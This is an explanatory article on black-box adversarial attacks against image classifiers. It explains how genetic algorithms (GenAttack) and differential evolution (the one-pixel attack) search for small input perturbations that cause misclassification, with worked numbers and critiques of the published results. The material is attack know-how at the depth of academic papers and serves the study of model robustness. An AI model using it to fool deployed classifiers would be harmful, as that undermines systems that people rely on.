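# Genetic algorithms and differential evolution for finding adversarial perturbations without gradients

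## What does the search look for, and what can it see?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, limited in size or kind, that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. The usual example is a photograph that an image classifier mislabels after someone changes its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel, but in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Evolutionary algorithms are one family of methods for black-box attacks. They keep a set of candidate changes, score each one by querying the model, and make new candidates from the better ones. Genetic algorithms do this by combining parts of good candidates and randomly altering the result, while differential evolution adds the scaled difference of two candidates to a third.

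### The optimisation problem

To a classifier, a greyscale image is a list x of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), one per pixel; a colour image has three numbers per pixel. The network F turns x into a list of probabilities, one for each class, which sum to 1. The label C(x) is the class with the largest probability. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first posed the attack on deep networks as a constrained optimisation problem. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces that label and leaves a valid image:

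minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = l and every entry of x + r lying in [0, 1].

The condition on the label is awkward because a label either changes or does not. They therefore minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for label l, and searched for the smallest weight on size that still produced the label. For a neural network, this method gives only an approximate answer.

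One can also turn the problem round, fixing the permitted size δ in advance and accepting any change within it that works:

find x′ such that C(x′) = t and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ δ.

Here t is the target class and p sets the norm used to measure size. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) states the problem in this form for its genetic algorithm. This form suits a population of candidates because the attacker can trim any candidate that exceeds the limit and then compare them all using only the model's output.

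Which output is better depends on the attack's goal. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities cat 0.70, fox 0.20 and dog 0.10. One candidate change moves these to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and another to 0.50, 0.15 and 0.35. Both leave the label as "cat". The first candidate is better for an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class, because cat leads fox by only 0.05. If the target is "dog", the second is better because it gives dog a higher probability, even though cat's lead is 0.15.

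Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and how much harder depends on how the target class is chosen. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguished between a target drawn at random, the easiest wrong class for the image, and the hardest. Two targeted success rates are comparable only if the targets were chosen the same way. When there are only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

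### Three ways to limit the change

Carlini and Wagner also give the three common measures of a perturbation's size. The L0 distance is the number of changed pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels with values (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.90). Adding (0, 0.30, 0, −0.40) changes two pixels, so L0 is 2. L2 is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.5, and L-infinity, the largest change to any pixel, is 0.4. Adding (0.10, −0.10, 0.10, 0.10) instead changes all four pixels, with an L2 of 0.2 and an L-infinity of 0.1. A limit of two changed pixels therefore allows only the first perturbation, while an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows only the second.

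The measures differ more on a real image. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 numbers. Changing every one of them by 0.01, which is under three brightness levels out of 255, gives an L2 distance of about 5.2, while turning a single pixel from black to white gives only 1.7. The type of limit therefore determines what the attacker searches for. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker chooses a small change for every value, while under a tight L0 limit, as in the one-pixel attack, the attacker chooses which pixels to change and what colour to give them.

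None of the three matches human perception, as Carlini and Wagner concede, so a perturbation within the limit may still be visible. The scale also matters when comparing limits, because 0.05 on the [0, 1] scale is about 13 on the 0–255 scale.

### What a gradient would tell the attacker

Small changes can have a large effect if they all push the same way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Under an L-infinity limit ε, the most damaging change moves every input by exactly ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the score rises by 1. If the attacker picks the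 signs at random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.01. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the aligned effect but multiplies the random one by only about 1.4, so the gap is wider for larger images.

A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image its gradient plays the part of the weights. The gradient lists, for every input value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises, and one backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

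r = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the step with ε = 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

Random noise is far less effective than a perturbation designed to fool the classifier. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with adversarial perturbations that had an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors. A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient, so it has to find by trial and error some of the pixel changes that work together to mislead the classifier.

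The simplest reason an outsider lacks the gradient is that the weights are on someone else's server, which returns only the outputs. Part of the system may also have no useful derivative. JPEG compression or a reduction in colour depth before the classifier changes values in jumps, so the slope is zero or undefined. Alzantot and colleagues point out that an attacker with full knowledge of the system can get round this by computing gradients as if that step left the image unchanged, but the attacker must know the step is there. Some inputs are also discrete. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine", and a program altered by small fractions may no longer run. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists discreteness among the main difficulties in attacking language models, along with the need to preserve meaning.

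### What comes back from a query, and three ways to use it

A query is one evaluation of the attacked model on one input. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the probability of each class. In a label-only attack, also called decision-based, the attacker sees only the top class. A score-based attacker can rank the two candidate changes to the cat photograph, but a label-only attacker gets "cat" both times and cannot tell which is closer to success. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that most real systems withhold scores, and introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a large change that already fools the model and shrinks it while keeping the label wrong.

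Estimates of how many queries label-only attacks need differ widely. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that they often need up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries. NIST reports that recent techniques for black-box attacks in general typically succeed with fewer than 1,000. Both figures could be right, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the limit on perturbation size, the data and whether the attack is targeted, since the count depends on all three.

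With either kind of feedback, there are three broad routes to a perturbation. One is to train a substitute model, use its gradients to find a perturbation, and submit the result to the real model. This works because perturbations often transfer between models, and it can take very few queries. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) stresses that a transfer attack needs no interaction with the attacked model, although some versions query it to train the substitute. But transfer is unreliable. When Szegedy and colleagues tested perturbed digits across six classifiers, the share that fooled a classifier they were not made for ranged from 2% to 87.1%. According to *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), success depends on how similar the substitute is to the target.

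Gradient estimation, the second route, involves changing the input slightly and estimating the slope from how the scores change. The naive version needs two queries per input value. Alzantot and colleagues calculate that this comes to 536,406 queries for one gradient of a 299 by 299 colour image, so practical versions reduce the number of queries.

The third route is direct search, which doesn't use gradients. It tries changed inputs and keeps the ones that do better. Random search keeps a single candidate, while evolutionary search keeps several and may combine them. Keeping several candidates is not obviously an advantage, because the score-based attack that *Tuning for Two Adversaries* calls state of the art is a simple random search over square-shaped changes.

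*BlackboxBench* (2023) and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) both sort attacks into score-based, decision-based and transfer-based. These categories mix the kind of feedback with the method of using it. An evolutionary attack can be score-based or decision-based. *Contract And Conquer* adds that black-box methods generally do not guarantee success. A failed search therefore does not prove that no adversarial perturbation exists within the limit.

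### The evolutionary loop and its query bill

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, give the general loop shared by the many variants. It begins with a population of N candidates. For an image attack, these might be N copies of the photograph, each with different random noise inside the size limit. The attacker submits each candidate to the model and uses the output to compute its fitness, the number used to compare candidates. In a targeted attack, this could be the probability of the target class. The attacker uses fitness to choose parents, makes new candidates from them by recombination, mutation or both, trims these to the size limit, and scores them too. A replacement rule then determines which old and new candidates form the next generation. The loop ends when a candidate gets the wanted label or the queries run out.

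This loop doesn't require derivatives, and the candidates don't have to be lists of numbers. Dong and colleagues stress that the same scheme can search over prompts or programs if someone designs suitable variation operators. For instance, a mutation might replace one word with a synonym.

The attacker queries the target model only to score candidates. Choosing parents, mixing them and trimming the results all happen on the attacker's own machine. If each generation produces N new candidates and the search runs for G generations, it takes N queries for the initial population plus N × G for the rest, or roughly N × G in total. Fifty candidates over 200 generations take about 10,000 queries. The same number of queries would allow ten candidates over 1,000 generations, which gives less variety at any one time but more rounds of improvement.

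The product is only a rough guide to the number of queries. A candidate that survives unchanged needs no second query if the model always returns the same answer to the same input, and a search that succeeds early makes no further queries. But if the attacker averages each fitness value over several versions of an image, every version adds a query.

### From hidden changes to evolved images

Adversarial inputs predate deep learning. NIST traces early work to 1988 and to studies from 2004 of evading linear spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and a group led by Battista Biggio independently used gradients to construct such inputs systematically. Szegedy's group did so for deep image networks. The following year, Goodfellow and colleagues found a fast way to construct them. All these methods assumed access to the model's internals.

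In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images from scratch. An image's fitness was the highest probability that a trained network gave it for any class. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, kept the best image so far for each class. At each step it picked a stored image at random, mutated it, and replaced the stored image for any class on which the mutated one scored higher. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but they got patterns that the networks labelled with near certainty and in which people saw no object.

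The results depended heavily on how the algorithm represented an image. When every pixel evolved independently, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce static-like images that a digit classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. The same encoding was less effective against a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes had images at 99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small networks that compute a colour from a pixel's position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median confidence reached 88.11% after only 5,000 generations.

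They also retrained the networks with the evolved images as an extra class. Fifteen rounds did not make the digit classifier any harder to fool, but one round cut the ImageNet network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought evolutionary search was "overkill". They fed Gaussian noise to a digit network and found that it put more than half its probability on some digit 98.35% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, taking one gradient step from noise produced an image that the network assigned to a chosen class in 75.3% of attempts on average. Their objection is strong for small networks but weaker for ImageNet, which they said might be an exception. Their shortcut to a chosen class also needs the gradient, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search used only the network's outputs.

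The search behind these fooling images maximises a class probability over all possible images, with no original photograph and no distance limit, so the results are not adversarial perturbations in the sense used above. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, describe a fooling image as a false positive, where the network reports an object that no person can see. A perturbed photograph is usually a false negative, where a person still sees the object but the network misses it. Nguyen and colleagues argued that fooling images exist because a classifier only learns to divide the space of images among its classes, so a class can include vast regions far from any training photograph. An unrestricted search may end up deep inside one of these regions, whereas an adversarial perturbation has to cross a class boundary with only a small change to a real image. Alzantot and colleagues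 (2018) turned the evolutionary method into an attack of this second kind by starting the population within the distance limit around a photograph and keeping it there.

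## How does a genetic algorithm find an adversarial image?

Alzantot and colleagues proposed GenAttack, a genetic algorithm for targeted, score-based attacks that limits the perturbation's L-infinity norm to at most δ. According to Dong and colleagues, many later evolutionary attacks build on the basic design of GenAttack and the one-pixel attack.

### The steps of the algorithm

The attacker starts with N copies of the image and adds a random number, drawn uniformly from −δ to δ, to every value in each copy. This noise rarely changes the label, but the model gives each copy a slightly different score, so some copies are already closer to being misclassified than others.

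The attacker submits each copy and computes its fitness from p, the probability that the model gives to the target class:

fitness = log p − log(1 − p).

This is the log-odds of the target class, using natural logarithms. It is zero when p = 0.5 and negative below that. Alzantot and colleagues write the second term as the log of the other classes' summed probabilities, which is equivalent because the probabilities sum to 1. They found it more efficient to reward a fall in the other classes as well than to use p alone. Since the other classes can only fall in total if the target rises, p and the log-odds rank candidates in the same order, but they space them differently. Two candidates with p = 0.0001 and p = 0.001 are less than a thousandth apart in probability but 2.3 apart in log-odds.

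The spacing matters because of how GenAttack selects parents. It converts the fitnesses F into probabilities with the softmax function, so that the chance of drawing candidate i as a parent is

P(i) = exp(Fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ/τ).

The number τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, exp(F) is the odds p/(1 − p), so a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its odds. The candidate with p = 0.001 is ten times as likely to become a parent as the one with p = 0.0001. If the fitness were p itself, their chances would be almost equal, and selection would barely favor better candidates early in the search, when every p is tiny.

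If the model assigns the best candidate to the target class, the attack stops. Otherwise, that candidate, called the elite, passes unchanged into the next generation. This ensures that the best fitness never falls, provided the model always gives the same scores to the same image.

Children fill the other N − 1 places. For each child, the attacker draws two parents independently, so the same candidate can be drawn twice. Recombination copies each value in the image from one parent or the other at random, with a bias that should favour the fitter parent. Each of the child's values then has probability ρ of mutating, which adds a random number between −αδ and αδ to it. Finally, the attacker clips the child, moving any value that is more than δ from the original back to that limit.

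### One generation with numbers

Take the four-pixel image (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.90), a limit of δ = 0.10 and a population of three. Suppose the original class still has the highest probability for all three candidates.

| Candidate | Noise added to the four pixels | p | Fitness | Odds | Chance of selection at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08, −0.03, 0.05, −0.09 | 0.12 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.12 |
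| B | −0.02, 0.06, −0.07, 0.04 | 0.27 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.05, 0.09, −0.01, −0.06 | 0.38 | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.55 |

Dividing each of the odds by their sum, 1.11, gives the last column. Candidate C is the elite and survives, so the attacker needs two children.

Suppose the draw picks C and B as the parents of the first child. Recombination takes pixels 1, 2 and 4 from C and pixel 3 from B, which gives noise of (0.05, 0.09, −0.07, −0.06). With α = 0.4, a mutation can change a value by up to 0.04. The random draw selects only pixel 2 and adds 0.03, which raises its noise to 0.12. Clipping reduces this to 0.10. The resulting child is the image (0.25, 0.60, 0.43, 0.84).

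For the second child, the draw picks C twice, which happens about 30% of the time. Recombining C with itself gives C, so only mutation can change the child. Here it moves pixel 4 by −0.02, giving noise of (0.05, 0.09, −0.01, −0.08). The new generation consists of C and the two children. Scoring it takes two queries, because the attacker already knows C's score.

The temperature τ controls how often the best candidate becomes a parent. At τ = 0.3, the default in Alzantot and colleagues' released code, A, B and C have chances of about 0.006, 0.16 and 0.84. At τ = 0.1, the value in their published commands for the two small datasets, C's chance is 0.993, so nearly every child is a mutated copy of C. The chances also depend on the gaps in fitness. If the three candidates were only 0.05 apart, each would be about 1.6 times as likely to become a parent as the one ranked below it, even at τ = 0.1.

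### The crossover formula in print and in code

The paper defines the bias in recombination by a formula. A child takes each value from the first parent with probability

p = f₁ / (f₁ + f₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the parents' fitnesses. This works if both fitnesses are positive, but with two negative ones it favours the worse parent. If C is the first parent and A the second, p = −0.5 / −2.5 = 0.2, so the child takes only a fifth of its values from the better parent. If one fitness were positive and the other negative, the formula could give a number below 0 or above 1, which is not a probability at all.

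Fitnesses in this attack are normally negative. A positive fitness means that the target class has more than half the total probability, which makes it the top class, and the attack has already stopped. So whenever GenAttack reaches the recombination step, no candidate has a fitness above zero, and the printed rule would always favour the worse of two unequal parents. The effect would be slight at the start, when two parents might typically have fitnesses of −10 and −11 and the better one would supply 48% of the values, but it would grow as the search neared success.

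The code that Alzantot and colleagues released does something else. It weights the parents by their selection probabilities:

p = P₁ / (P₁ + P₂).

For C and A at τ = 1, this gives 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.12), or about 0.82, so the better parent supplies most of the child. Softmax works with negative fitnesses because it depends only on the differences between them. The paper also describes choosing values "according to the selection probabilities", which fits the code better than the formula. An attack rebuilt from the printed formula will use a different algorithm from the one in the code.

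The code also differs from the paper in how it creates the starting noise. In the paper, this noise covers every value in the image. The code uses the mutation routine, so each starting candidate has noise on only a fraction ρ of its values. With the published command for large images without the additions described below, ρ is 0.005, or about 1,300 of 268,203 values.

The paper also clips each child before storing it, while the program stores the noise unclipped and clips only the image it submits. A stored value can therefore drift past the limit. If the limit is 0.10 and the stored noise is 0.14, a mutation of −0.03 leaves 0.11, and the submitted image doesn't change. Values in the submitted image that reach the limit therefore tend to stay there. This may do no harm, since the most damaging perturbation against a linear model puts every value at the limit.

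### Why the population is only six

Evolutionary algorithms often use dozens or hundreds of candidates, but Alzantot and colleagues used six. Their reason was the cost in queries. Since the elite needs no second query, the rough count of N × G for G generations becomes

G × (N − 1) + 1 queries,

where the extra 1 is for the elite's place in the first generation. With six candidates, each generation costs five queries. Moving to eleven candidates would double this to ten, which pays only if the search then finishes in fewer than half as many generations.

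In a test on 20 images, larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total. Alzantot and colleagues judged a population of six a reasonable compromise. Twenty images is a small sample, though, and the commands they published for the two small datasets use a population of four. The best size probably depends on the model and the other settings.

An attacker who is less concerned about queries can use far more of them. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) gave every algorithm they compared a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations, which allows as many as 250,000 evaluations for one run on one image. They wanted to use adversarial attacks to test optimisation algorithms, so they weren't trying to save queries.

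The usual argument for a large population is that a small one may settle too early on one of the problem's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves but that are worse than others elsewhere. Zarzecki and Arabas argue that adversarial attacks have many local optima. They ran a simple local search many times on each image. The search raised one random pixel value at a time, kept the change if it did not worsen the objective, and stopped when the label changed. They then reduced each altered value as far as they could while keeping the wrong label. Different random seeds led to different perturbations, some better than others, and they took this as evidence of many local optima.

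That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The same search would also end in different places on a linear classifier, whose score has no local optima. The search stops as soon as it crosses the class boundary, and the random order of pixels decides where that happens. The experiment does show that many different perturbations can fool the model on one image. GenAttack needs to find only one that is within the limit, which helps explain why six candidates can be enough.

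### Two additions for large images

Each image given to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, has 268,203 values. Searching over that many values would normally require a large population. To avoid this, Alzantot and colleagues made two changes to GenAttack.

Alzantot and colleagues evolved a grid of noise smaller than the image. Each candidate has 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 numbers, about a tenth as many as the image. Before each query, the attacker enlarges the grid to the size of the image by bilinear resizing and adds it to the photograph. Bilinear resizing sets the noise at each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest grid values, so one grid value affects a patch of neighbouring pixels. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so noise that is within the limit on the grid stays within it after enlargement. The attacker gives up fine patterns in which adjacent pixels change in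 opposite directions, but Alzantot and colleagues found that the attack still kept its success rate and needed far fewer queries.

Their other change was to make mutation gentler when progress stops. Early in the search, few values are helping, so a large random change has a fair chance of improving a candidate. Later, many values already help, and altering half of them at once will usually undo more than it gains. GenAttack therefore counts plateaus, which are runs of 100 generations in which the elite's fitness does not improve. After k plateaus, the mutation rate and range are

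ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ).

At first, mutation alters half the values in a child, each by up to 40% of the limit. With δ = 0.05, each value can change by up to 0.02, or about five brightness levels out of 255. The range reaches its minimum after ten plateaus, when a mutation can change a value by at most two levels. The rate takes sixteen plateaus to reach 0.1, which requires at least about 8,000 queries because each plateau lasts at least 100 generations.

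The released code detects plateaus differently. It tracks how far the target class is behind the leading class, and it detects a plateau after 100 generations without improvement if that gap is under 0.40, or after 300 if the gap is larger. It also mutates every value in each of the first ten or so generations, which makes up for the sparse starting noise.

When Alzantot and colleagues tuned the attack, this schedule needed fewer queries than any fixed mutation rate they tried. But in *GenGradAttack*, Agarwal and Pope (2024) found that a fixed rate worked best for a modified version of the attack. The schedule's benefit may therefore depend on the rest of the algorithm.

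### Results on undefended models

Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack in 2018 on correctly classified images, with a random target class for each. They allowed up to 100,000 queries per image on the two small datasets and 1,000,000 on ImageNet. The models in the table had no defence against adversarial perturbations.

| Model attacked | Limit δ | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
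| MNIST digit classifier | 0.30 | 1,000 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.05 | 1,000 | 96.5% | 804 |
| Inception-v3, without the two additions | 0.05 | 100 | 100% | 97,493 |
| Inception-v3, with both additions | 0.05 | 100 | 100% | 11,081 |

These query counts were very low at the time. ZOO, an earlier attack based on gradient estimation, needed a median of about two million queries on each of the small datasets. On Inception-v3, a median run of the full GenAttack lasted about 2,200 generations. The two additions together cut the median query count by a factor of nearly nine, but the table only compares using both with using neither, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. In the published example of a squirrel image that ends up classified as a "parking meter", the attack took 74,171 queries without the additions and 11,696 with them.

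The medians cover only successful attacks, so the CIFAR-10 figure understates how many queries an attacker actually uses. A success rate of 96.5% on 1,000 images means 35 failures. If each failure used its full allowance of 100,000 queries, the failures alone took 3.5 million queries. That averages 3,500 for each of the 1,000 images, more than four times the median.

The number of queries also depends heavily on the chosen target. Agarwal and Pope's attack, which adds a gradient-estimation step to GenAttack, needed 26 queries to turn one handwritten 2 into a "3" and 42,956 to turn a 3 into a "7".

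Agarwal and Pope report a median of 556 queries on MNIST, compared with 996 for GenAttack, and 7,254 on Inception-v3, compared with 11,201. This saving is doubtful because their counts may leave out the queries needed to estimate a gradient. The counts they give for individual runs, including 26, 96 and 5,986, are all one more than a multiple of five. GenAttack's formula produces the same pattern for a population of six, with one query per child and none for a gradient estimate. If the gradient queries are missing, the true saving is smaller and may not exist.

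The size of the limit on the perturbation can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Zarzecki and Arabas attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with several optimisers and counted any wrong class as a success. At a limit of 0.01, practically all attacks failed. Without a penalty on the size of the noise, their classical evolutionary algorithm succeeded in 2.6% of runs, always on the first query, so the starting noise alone changed the label and the search added nothing. At limits of 0.1 and 0.2, most of the methods changed the label of most images. GenAttack's limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.05, which is between these values.

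Query counts have fallen further since 2018. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports medians of 50 to 116 queries for three attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% accuracy, under a tighter perturbation limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. The raw counts overstate the improvement because these attacks only had to make the model misclassify an image, whereas GenAttack had to reach a random target class.

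### Changing the fitness function

Later genetic attacks keep the same loop but change parts of it. POBA-GA, which Dong and colleagues describe, includes perturbation size in the fitness, and *MoCo-EA* (2026) replaces value-by-value crossover with points on a curve between the parents. In *IGAff* (2025), Echim, Preda and colleagues combine random noise with affine transformations, such as rotating or shifting the image, and report gains of up to 8.82% over similar methods.

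Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, changed the fitness function and evolved the list of random numbers that the generator in a generative adversarial network turns into a realistic image of a requested class. The list has 100 numbers for MNIST and 80 for CIFAR-10. To choose each parent, their genetic algorithm draws three candidates at random and takes the best. It swaps a section of the list between two parents and mutates with Gaussian noise. Each fitness evaluation generates an image and submits it to the classifier.

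They compared two fitness functions. Write p₁ and p₂ for the classifier's highest and second-highest probabilities, and c for the probability of the requested class. Then

f₁ = 1 − p₁ and f₂ = 1 − (p₁ − p₂) + (1 − c).

The function f₁ rewards any loss of confidence, regardless of whether the classifier is right. Suppose the generator was asked for a 3. If the classifier gives "3" a probability of 0.90 and "5" a probability of 0.05, f₁ is 0.10. Swapping the two probabilities leaves f₁ unchanged, even though the image now fools the classifier. The function f₂ distinguishes the two cases, with a value of 0.25 for the correct answer and 1.10 for the wrong one.

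However, neither function directly measures whether the label is wrong. If the classifier gives "3" a probability of 0.46 and "5" a probability of 0.44, it is still right, but f₁ is 0.54 and f₂ is 1.52, both higher than for the confident mistake. GenAttack's log-odds for the target "5" would rank the two images in the opposite order. Nesmachnow and Toutouh want near-ties because their definition of an attack includes images whose top two classes are almost equally likely.

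The algorithm ran 30 times for each MNIST digit and worked best with a population of 50 and 400 generations. Of 1.5 million generated images, 24% were successful attacks with f₁ and 35% with f₂. The digits 3, 4 and 5 each produced more than 50,000 attacks, while 6 and 9 produced fewer than 15,000. On CIFAR-10, where a population of 100 worked best, the success rate reached 75%.

These percentages aren't comparable to GenAttack's 100% and 96.5%. They are the share of all images made during the search, including early generations, that count as attacks, whereas GenAttack's rates are the share of photographs for which the search eventually succeeded. The generated images also have no original to stay close to, so no L-infinity limit applies. The requested class serves as the true label, so unless someone checks the images, a 6 drawn so badly that a person would also misread it can count as a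 success.

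## How does differential evolution find the few pixels that matter?

GenAttack needs a schedule to make its mutations gentler as the search goes on. Differential evolution (DE), which Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published in 1997, doesn't need one because the distances between the candidates set the size of each step. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used DE in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* under the opposite kind of limit to GenAttack's, changing only one pixel of an image but allowing it to take any colour.

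### The algorithm

DE keeps N candidates, each a list of numbers, and in every generation it makes one challenger for each of them. To challenge candidate i, the attacker draws three other candidates, a, b and c, at random and computes

mutant = a + F × (b − c).

The difference b − c gives the direction and length of the step, and the scale factor F, usually between 0 and 1, shortens it. The algorithm draws the candidates without regard to their fitness.

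An optional crossover then creates a child that takes each number from the mutant with probability CR and from candidate i otherwise. If CR is 1, the child is the mutant.

The attacker queries the model on the child and compares the child's fitness only with candidate i's. If the child is better, it replaces candidate i. Each generation therefore takes N queries, and the search never loses its best candidate, because only a better one can replace it.

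### Why the steps shrink

If the candidates' values for one of the numbers have a standard deviation of s, the difference between the values of two randomly drawn candidates has a standard deviation of √2 × s. The step F × (b − c) therefore has a standard deviation of F × √2 × s, or about 0.71s when F = 0.5. If the candidates start evenly spread across an image 32 pixels wide, s is about 9 pixels and a typical step is six or seven pixels. Once the survivors are within a pixel or so of one another, a typical step is less than a pixel.

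Each number has its own spread across the candidates, so its step size adapts separately. If all the candidates change the same pixel but to different colours, b − c is zero for the position and the search only tries new colours. But once a number is the same in every candidate, mutation can never change it again, even if its value is poor.

Mutation alone produces candidates more spread out than the current population, because the starting point a varies as well as the step. The mutants have a variance of s² × (1 + 2F²), so with F = 0.5 their standard deviation is about 22% larger than the population's. The population contracts because children in poor regions score worse than their parents and are discarded. If every candidate scores the same, no child replaces its parent and the steps don't shrink. Later variants such as JADE and SHADE also adjust F during the run.

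### Why the population stays varied

Su and colleagues say they chose DE partly because it preserves diversity. In GenAttack at a low temperature, one strong candidate can be the parent of nearly the whole next generation. In DE, every candidate is equally likely to be drawn as a, so the best one is the starting point for only about one child per generation. Even if every child built from it or its descendants survives, their number only roughly doubles each generation, so they need about nine generations to fill a population of 400.

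The drawback of comparing each child only with its parent is that DE discards some good children. Suppose candidate i gives the target class a probability of 0.12 and its child gives 0.09. DE drops the child, even if half the population scores below 0.05.

Su and colleagues ran DE without crossover, which weakens the protection. The child then inherits nothing from candidate i, so a child from one corner of the image can replace a candidate in another. DE slows the population's convergence on the best region but doesn't prevent it.

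### One pixel as five numbers

Each candidate in the one-pixel attack is five numbers, (x, y, R, G, B), that give a pixel's position and new colour. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible changes. The search has only five dimensions, compared with 268,203 for GenAttack on a large image. The same encoding can describe changes to several pixels or the placement of a sticker on a physical object.

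Su and colleagues used 400 candidates, F = 0.5 and at most 100 generations. They drew the starting positions uniformly from the whole image and each colour value from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. Nearly a third of these colour values fall outside the valid range of 0 to 255. If the program clips them to the nearest valid value, about two thirds of the starting pixels have at least one colour channel at 0 or 255.

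For CIFAR-10, the fitness is the probability of a chosen target class, and the search stops once this exceeds 50%. For ImageNet, the search minimises the probability of the true class and stops once this falls below 5%.

Take three candidates:

- a = (10, 12, 200, 40, 30)
- b = (20, 8, 120, 90, 60)
- c = (14, 16, 100, 30, 80)

The difference b − c is (6, −8, 20, 60, −20), and half of it is (3, −4, 10, 30, −10). Adding this half to a gives the child, (13, 8, 210, 70, 20). The child's pixel is three columns to the right of a's and four rows away, and its color is a slightly yellower red.

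The paper prints the formula with a plus sign, as a + F × (b + c). With the same three candidates, this would give (27, 24, 310, 100, 100), which has an impossible red value of 310. With F = 0.5, the printed rule always adds the average of b and c to a, so a population centred on a colour value of 128 would have children centred on 256. The steps also wouldn't shrink as the candidates converge, because three identical candidates would produce a child with all their values doubled.

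The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the standard formula has a minus sign. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018) print the plus sign again in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, but describe the step in words as the scaled difference between two candidates.

### Success rates on two versions of CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three types of network on the original CIFAR-10 test set and on a test set from the competition site Kaggle. The Kaggle set has 300,000 images, including some that are rotated, blurred or clipped and some with random bad pixels. The table gives untargeted success rates and, for the Kaggle experiment, the average number of evaluations per adversarial image.

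| Network | DE, Kaggle set | Random search, Kaggle set | DE, original test set | Average evaluations (DE, Kaggle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% | 16,000 |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% | 12,400 |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% | 20,000 |

The original test set is a better guide to how often one pixel can fool a network, although the higher figures from the Kaggle set are better known. Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images from the original set, but on the Kaggle set they attacked every image they drew and treated the network's prediction as the true label. The networks misclassified about 12% to 15% of images. Misclassified images often lie close to a class boundary, which makes their labels easier to change, and a change that corrects the label still counts as a success.

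This counting can explain only part of the difference. Even if every misclassified image counted as a success, that would add at most 15 percentage points, while the gaps between the two sets range from 32 to 46. Su and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to noise in the Kaggle images, which makes the networks less accurate and less confident. They also altered two of the networks slightly between the experiments.

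They also measured untargeted success differently on the Kaggle set, where they ran nine targeted attacks per image, one for each wrong class, and counted the image as a success if any of them worked. This difference probably matters little, because when they tried both methods on the original set, the nine targeted attacks gave rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to those of a single untargeted attack.

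It does affect the number of evaluations. The averages in the table equal 31 to 50 generations of 400 candidates, but like GenAttack's medians, they leave out failed attacks. On the All Convolutional Network, only 19.82% of targeted attacks succeeded. If each failure used its full 40,000 evaluations, trying all nine wrong classes took about 317,000 evaluations per image. An attacker who accepts any wrong class would stop at the first success or run one untargeted search.

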